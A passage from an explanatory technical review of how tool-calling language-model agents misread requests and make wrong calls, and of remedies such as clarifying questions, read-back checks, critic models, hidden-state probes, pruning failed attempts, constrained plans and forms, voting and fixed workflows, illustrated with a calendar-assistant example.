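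With several agents, the best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. One policy instead estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask, and it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost. It also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks. The mathematical model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and it gives agents no option to guess. It can therefore help a builder schedule questions, but not decide whether a guess would be good enough.

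Earlier dialogue researchers preferred guessing to asking. In *A Robust System for Natural Spoken Dialogue* (1996), Allen, Miller and colleagues described TRAINS-95, which planned train routes with a user who spoke to it. They designed it on the principle that when something is ambiguous, "it is better to choose a specific interpretation" and risk a mistake than to start a clarifying exchange. By 2004 Ballim and Pallotta had repeated this advice for a telephone directory service in *The role of robust semantic analysis in spoken language dialogue systems*. Neither group tested guessing against asking, although Allen and colleagues planned to.

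The advice suited their systems. The speech recognizer in TRAINS-95 got about 30% of words wrong, so a system that asked about every doubt would have asked constantly. The user saw each proposed route on a map and could reject it at once. In one exchange, the system showed a route and reported delays at two cities, and the user said "No" and asked to go via Cincinnati instead. Until the plan was final, the user could correct a wrong guess with one more sentence.

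Allen and colleagues added that success depends on the system's ability to recognize and interpret corrections, and they put considerable effort into that. Language models interpret corrections far better than a 1995 program could, but Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that they often stick to their first answer. Guessing first is therefore reasonable for a calendar entry that the user will see, provided that the harness handles corrections well. If the user replies that the call should be on the 18th, the harness can combine the request and the correction into one complete instruction and start a fresh conversation from that. It also has to pass on what the agent has already done, or the new run will have no record that the entry has moved.

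## Checking calls and giving the model less to interpret

Asking the user helps only when the model treats a request as ambiguous. A model that confidently reads "next Friday" as the 11th won't ask, so something outside the model has to stop the wrong call or limit the damage. Software can check the call before it runs, check the records afterwards, or leave the model fewer decisions to make.

### Rules, read-back and approval

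A schema check examines only the call, but a stricter rule can compare the call with the user's words. If the request says London and the call says Manchester, ordinary code can detect the mismatch. Gurram, whose harness planted that error, tried such a check on recorded runs and found that it separated the runs with a planted error from the clean ones. This result was partly guaranteed, because the planted value always differed from the one in the request, so Gurram offers the check only as a direction for further work. The rule also works only for values that the model copies. If the user writes "next Friday", the rule can't check whether the call should use 11 December or 18 December, because neither date appears in the request.

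After a write, the harness can fetch the record again and compare it with the call. This read-back catches updates that never took effect, like the missing folder in the Gemini CLI incident, and values that changed between the model and the tool. It doesn't catch misread requests, because the record will still match the call.

Holding some calls until the user approves them gives a person the chance to catch a misreading. The calendar assistant should ask for approval before it calls `send_message`. The user has a fair chance of noticing the wrong date if the request reads "Tell Sam Okafor that the budget call is on Friday 11 December?", but not if it shows a call containing `evt_201`. Even a clear request fails if nobody reads it, and the man who received 72 eggs seems to have checked out the cart himself. If an assistant asks for approval of every call and nearly all of them are right,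 its user will probably learn to click yes without reading.

### A second model as critic

A critic is a second model that reads the conversation and the assistant's proposed response, and describes any mistake so that the assistant can revise the response. *ToolCritic* (Hamad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines eight kinds of mistake for its critic to find, including choosing the wrong tool, calling a tool before the user has supplied the necessary details, and telling the user about a call that never happened. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert one mistake into each of 2,400 correct dialogues, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the critic on these and an equal number of correct ones. On dialogues held back from training, the critic found about 90% of the inserted mistakes, and about 80% of its warnings were right.

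They then tested it on mistakes that three assistants made themselves. The table gives the share of dialogues in which the assistant made every necessary call correctly and took no unnecessary action.

| Assistant | No correction | Reviews its own response | Critic names the type of mistake | Critic also explains the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 27.9% |
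| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

The Llama figures varied too much between two runs to show much. For the other two models, an explanation helped more than a label, presumably because a label like "wrong argument" doesn't identify which argument is wrong. Even with full feedback, 46% of Claude's actions, such as bookings, were incorrect. The critic also covers only the tools it was trained on, and Hamad and colleagues don't claim that it works on others.

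A correction can also spoil a run that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* is a 2026 study of critics that interrupt an agent partway through a task.

The study gives a rule for when interrupting helps. Let p be the agent's failure rate without a critic, r the chance that an interruption rescues a run that would have failed, and d the chance that it ruins a run that would have succeeded. The critic helps overall when p × r exceeds (1 − p) × d, which is the same as

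p > d / (r + d)

Suppose r is 30% and d is 10%, so the threshold is 25%. An agent that fails 60% of the time gains 14 points from the critic, while one that fails 10% of the time loses 6.

The critic in these experiments predicted failure well. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it rated a random failing run as more likely to fail than a random successful one (guessing would give 50%). Yet it consistently failed to improve performance and made some models much worse. Even perfect predictions would have gained only 4 to 8 points. ToolCritic's larger gain fits the rule, since its assistants failed more than 85% of dialogues without help and so had few successful runs that a critic could disrupt. A builder whose agent already succeeds 90% of the time should measure r and d on a small trial before adding a critic.

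### Reading errors from inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token in the text as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from those numbers without changing the model. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a tool call was wrong.

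They ran 18 open-weight models on 750 requests each from BFCL, whose answer key labelled every call right or wrong. They then took the hidden state at the last token of each call, when the model has processed both the request and the whole call. Writing this list of numbers as z, the probe computes

P(call is wrong) = σ(w · z + b)

Training finds a constant b and a vector w, which holds one weight for each number in z. The function σ turns the weighted sum plus b into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers trained on 70% of the calls, tested on the other 30%, and fitted a separate probe for every fifth layer.

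Probes on most models had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, and the middle and later layers worked best. Probes on models with 70 billion parameters scored about 0.06 higher than those on models with about 8 billion. A simpler signal, how low a probability the model assigned to its own call, had an average AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones.

These scores are less impressive as a basis for blocking calls. When set to catch 90% of the wrong calls, probes on the 70-billion-parameter models also flagged about 34% of the correct ones, and probes on the smaller models flagged 50% to 60%. If 100 of every 1,000 calls are wrong, a probe on a large model would flag 90 wrong calls and 306 correct ones, so fewer than one in four flagged calls would be wrong. The probe would work better for choosing which calls to review, because someone could check 396 calls instead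 of 1,000 and miss only ten errors.

Unlike a schema check, a probe can detect calls that are valid but wrong. On a second set of about 35,000 calls, probes trained only on wrong values had an AUROC of at least 0.92. But when the researchers trained probes on one set of calls and tested them on the other, the best AUROC was 0.70 to 0.75. A builder would therefore need labelled calls from their own tools. They would also need the model's hidden states, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide.

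BFCL's requests are unambiguous, so the study doesn't show whether a probe would flag a misread "next Friday", where the model may have calculated the date correctly from the wrong interpretation.

### Stopping a run, or deleting its mistakes

Gurram also tested a monitor that used fixed rules to stop suspicious runs without giving an answer. One rule stopped a run at the second validation or tool error. Another stopped it if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor stopped 33.5% of runs, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

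Any system that answers less often gives fewer wrong answers, so Gurram compared the monitor with declining the same number of tasks at random. That would have brought the share down to 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 points came from the monitor's choice of which tasks to decline. These figures use the lenient word-matching grader. The stricter code could grade 475 of the tasks, and the monitor declined 186 of them. GPT-4o-mini without the monitor had got 100 of those 186 wrong, while a random 186 would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of that difference is variation between runs, but the monitor clearly wasn't picking out the wrong answers, partly because its rule about numbers reacted to list numbering and parts of dates.

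The rule about tool errors did no better against planted wrong arguments. It stopped 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one, because a valid call for the wrong city produces no error.

When a call produces an error, the harness can remove the failed attempt from what the model reads next. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRUNETIR* on competition mathematics, with models that wrote and ran Python code as a tool. Once the model fixes a failed call, the harness deletes the failed attempts and keeps the one that worked. If the model can't fix the call within two more turns, the harness deletes all the attempts and restarts the model from the point before the first one. After two such restarts in a row, it tells the model to continue without the tool.

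On one set of problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 72.7%, and it made 4.2 calls per problem instead of 7.7. Deleting fixed mistakes accounted for 2.4 points of the gain, restarting for 5.1 and suspending the tool for 3.1. The same types of error came back less often even though the evidence of earlier mistakes had been deleted. This fits Laban and Hayashi's finding that a model's own wrong attempts lower its later scores. The larger Qwen3-14B gained less, from 71.7% to 76.0%.

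The method relies on error messages, so it leaves a wrong but valid call in the context. It also suits a Python sandbox better than a calendar. If a call sends Sam a message and then times out, deleting the record of the call could lead the model to send the message again.

### Plans and forms instead of free choice

The other family of remedies gives the model less to decide. Harikumar (2026), in *PlanCompiler*, had a model write a single plan for a data-processing task by choosing from 25 ready-made operations, such as reading a file, filtering rows or sorting. Before anything runs, code applies seven checks to the plan:

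- Every operation exists.
- Every connection joins operations that are in the plan.
- Each operation's output has the type that the next one needs.
- The plan has no loops.
- No operation is left unconnected.
- Every operation after the first has exactly one input.
- Every required setting has a value.

If the plan passes, code assembles it into a program and runs it without calling the model again.

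PlanCompiler, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, succeeded on 278 of 300 tasks, counting a task only if all three attempts worked. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote their own programs, succeeded on 202 and 187. Planning with PlanCompiler cost $0.36 in total, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1 and $18.39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some of PlanCompiler's lead comes from Harikumar designing the tasks around its operations. About 45% of GPT-4.1's 98 failures came from column names, such as "total" or "frequency" where the grader required "count", which PlanCompiler's counting operation always uses. If the grader had ignored column names, GPT-4.1 would have succeeded on about 246 tasks and PlanCompiler on about 291.

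In nine of PlanCompiler's 22 failures, the model confused a database with a file or a table, and the checks rejected the plan. In the other 13, the model counted rows with its own database query instead of the counting operation, and the column got the wrong name. These programs ran without an error, so the failures were silent. The checks confirm that a setting has a value but not that the value is right. During development, plans that omitted the sort direction had silently sorted in ascending order when the task asked for descending. Harikumar made the direction a required setting, but a plan can still give the wrong one.

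In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) compared three designs that gave the model different amounts of freedom on the same tasks. Users asked questions about a program's source code, such as how user input reaches a database, and the system had to answer them with Joern, a code-analysis tool with its own little-used query language. In the first design, the model wrote the query. In the second, it filled in a form with five query types and a few other fields, and code turned the form into a query. In the third, it worked as an agent with five tools and up to ten steps. Each model attempted 20 tasks three times.

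| Model | Writes the query | Fills in a form | Works as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | Too many technical failures |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

The agent used about eight times as many tokens as the form and solved no task that the form didn't also solve. Compounding errors, which Narasimhan suggests as a cause, can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% accuracy per step an average run of 4.8 steps would succeed 60% of the time. Eight of Qwen 72B's 60 runs reached the step limit without an answer. The grading was also stricter for the agent, which wrote its answer as text, but a more lenient comparison raised Qwen 72B's score only to 35.0%.

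The small models gained little because they often filled in the form incorrectly. Only 65.0% of Qwen 7B's attempts and 53.3% of Llama 8B's produced a form that the code could use. When the form was usable, Qwen's answer was right 54% of the time and Llama's 66%, about as often as for the large models, though the usable forms may have come from the easier tasks. Constrained decoding would make every form usable, but Ray's experiments showed that many of the additional forms could be wrong.

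Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the researcher wrote all of them. The code that translates the forms also covers every task in the benchmark, but it is unlikely to cover every question people ask in practice.

### Voting on a million small steps

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reduced each step much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, covered a single move. The prompt gave the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the new position.

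For every move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. In general, if each answer is right with probability p, the votes are independent and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table shows the resulting chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right.

| Lead required (k) | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
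|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes. The system made every move correctly.

It also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Such answers were wrong more often, and the researchers took them as a sign that the model had become confused. Constrained decoding would have hidden the formatting errors, so they could not have served as a warning.

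The formula assumes that the votes fail independently. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got no move wrong both times. Over the full million moves, however, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, at least until the filter removed some of these cases.

Voting fails once a shared error makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, and one such step in a million would have ruined the Hanoi run. Suppose the calendar assistant reads "next Friday" as the 11th 60% of the time and as the 18th 40% of the time, and the user means the 18th. A single answer is right 40% of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three is right 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by six is right only 8% of the time, because requiring a larger lead makes the more common reading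 more likely to win.

The puzzle avoids this because the positions of the disks contain everything needed for the next step, so the model has nothing to interpret. The note, by contrast, left out the Acme invoice. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle and that they tested only whether a model can follow a plan. They mostly leave planning to future work.

### Fixed workflows and free agents

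All three systems fix in advance some decisions that an agent would otherwise make. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which concerns customs codes for traded goods, makes the usual argument that when the stages of a task are stable and known, a fixed sequence of model calls varies less from run to run, is easier to debug and keeps costs under control. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work this way.

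Both approaches are less flexible. PlanCompiler can't use the same operation twice, combine two tables or take a different path depending on a result. If a question doesn't fit Narasimhan's form, a programmer has to extend it. Narasimhan limits the argument to domains with a formal structure and accepts that a model's ability to plan and improvise is valuable where nobody knows in advance which actions a request will require.

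One compromise is to let agents explore and then turn what works into ordinary code, which needs no model calls. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a platform that does this. Over eight months, the platform's costs fell by more than 70% while its workload doubled. These results come from one organization, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. The approach helps less with one-off problems, and the platform can turn a pattern into code too early, after too few examples. For that reason, people review the final code, and the platform can return a workflow to the agents.

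*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes a shared library of tested workflows for personal assistants. A workflow for booking hotels, for example, could not delete files, even if the model misread the request. The proposal has no results so far. Its proponents expect each workflow to take far more time and resources to build than a single improvised run, so building one is worthwhile only if it can serve many people's requests.

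Better models may make some of these fixed parts unnecessary. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) describes one agent that proposes equations for how materials behave and another that inspects them. The researchers made inspection compulsory because even Claude Opus 4.7, when unchecked, proposed physically invalid equations about one time in ten. They present compulsory inspection as the right balance for current models, not as a general rule.

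It is unclear from the experiments how the benefit changes as models improve. In Harikumar's test, a small model with a fixed structure beat two stronger models without one, which suggests that structure can make up for a weaker model. In Narasimhan's test, the form helped the large models more than the small ones, but all the models in that comparison are well behind current ones.

Whether a fixed part of the system is worth keeping as models improve probably depends on what it is for. A compulsory inspection makes up for the model's errors, so it becomes less worthwhile as they get rarer. If one proposal in ten is bad, it takes ten inspections on average to find one, but if one in a thousand is bad, it takes a thousand. A limit on damage, such as a booking workflow that can't delete files, adds almost no work per run, so there is little reason to remove it even if the model seldom errs.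 With either kind, the model still has to interpret the request to choose a workflow and fill in its values.

### The calendar call with safeguards

Suppose the developer of the calendar assistant adds four measures. First, instead of choosing an event or calculating a date, the model fills in a short form with words from the request: "Sam" for the person, "call" for the event and "next Friday" for the time. Ordinary code then searches the calendar and finds three calls with a Sam, and a rule for "next" followed by a weekday gives two dates.

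Second, the code has more than one candidate, so it asks the user which call and which Friday. It offers the choices as buttons so that no model has to interpret the reply. The user picks the budget call and 18 December. The question is worth asking because this change also leads to a message to Sam.

Third, after `update_event` runs, the harness reads the entry back. If an adapter has treated 15:00 as New York time, the calendar now shows 20:00, which doesn't match the call, so the harness stops before anyone tells Sam. Fourth, once the developer has corrected the time, the assistant shows the user the message to Sam, with the day, date and hour written out, and waits for approval.

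| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Form filled in with the user's words | Invented identifiers and miscalculated dates | Words copied wrongly, such as "this Friday" |
| Question when there are several candidates | The wrong Sam, the wrong call and the wrong Friday | Ambiguous phrases that the developer has no rule for |
| Read-back | The shifted hour, or an update that never took effect | Any misreading, because the entry matches the call |
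| Approval before the message | Any error that the user notices | Any error that the user overlooks |

The first two measures work here because the developer foresaw "next Friday". If the user wrote "the Friday after the board meets" and the code had no rule for that phrase, the model would have to work out the date itself. If it looked up the wrong board meeting, only the user could catch the mistake, when the assistant asked for approval.
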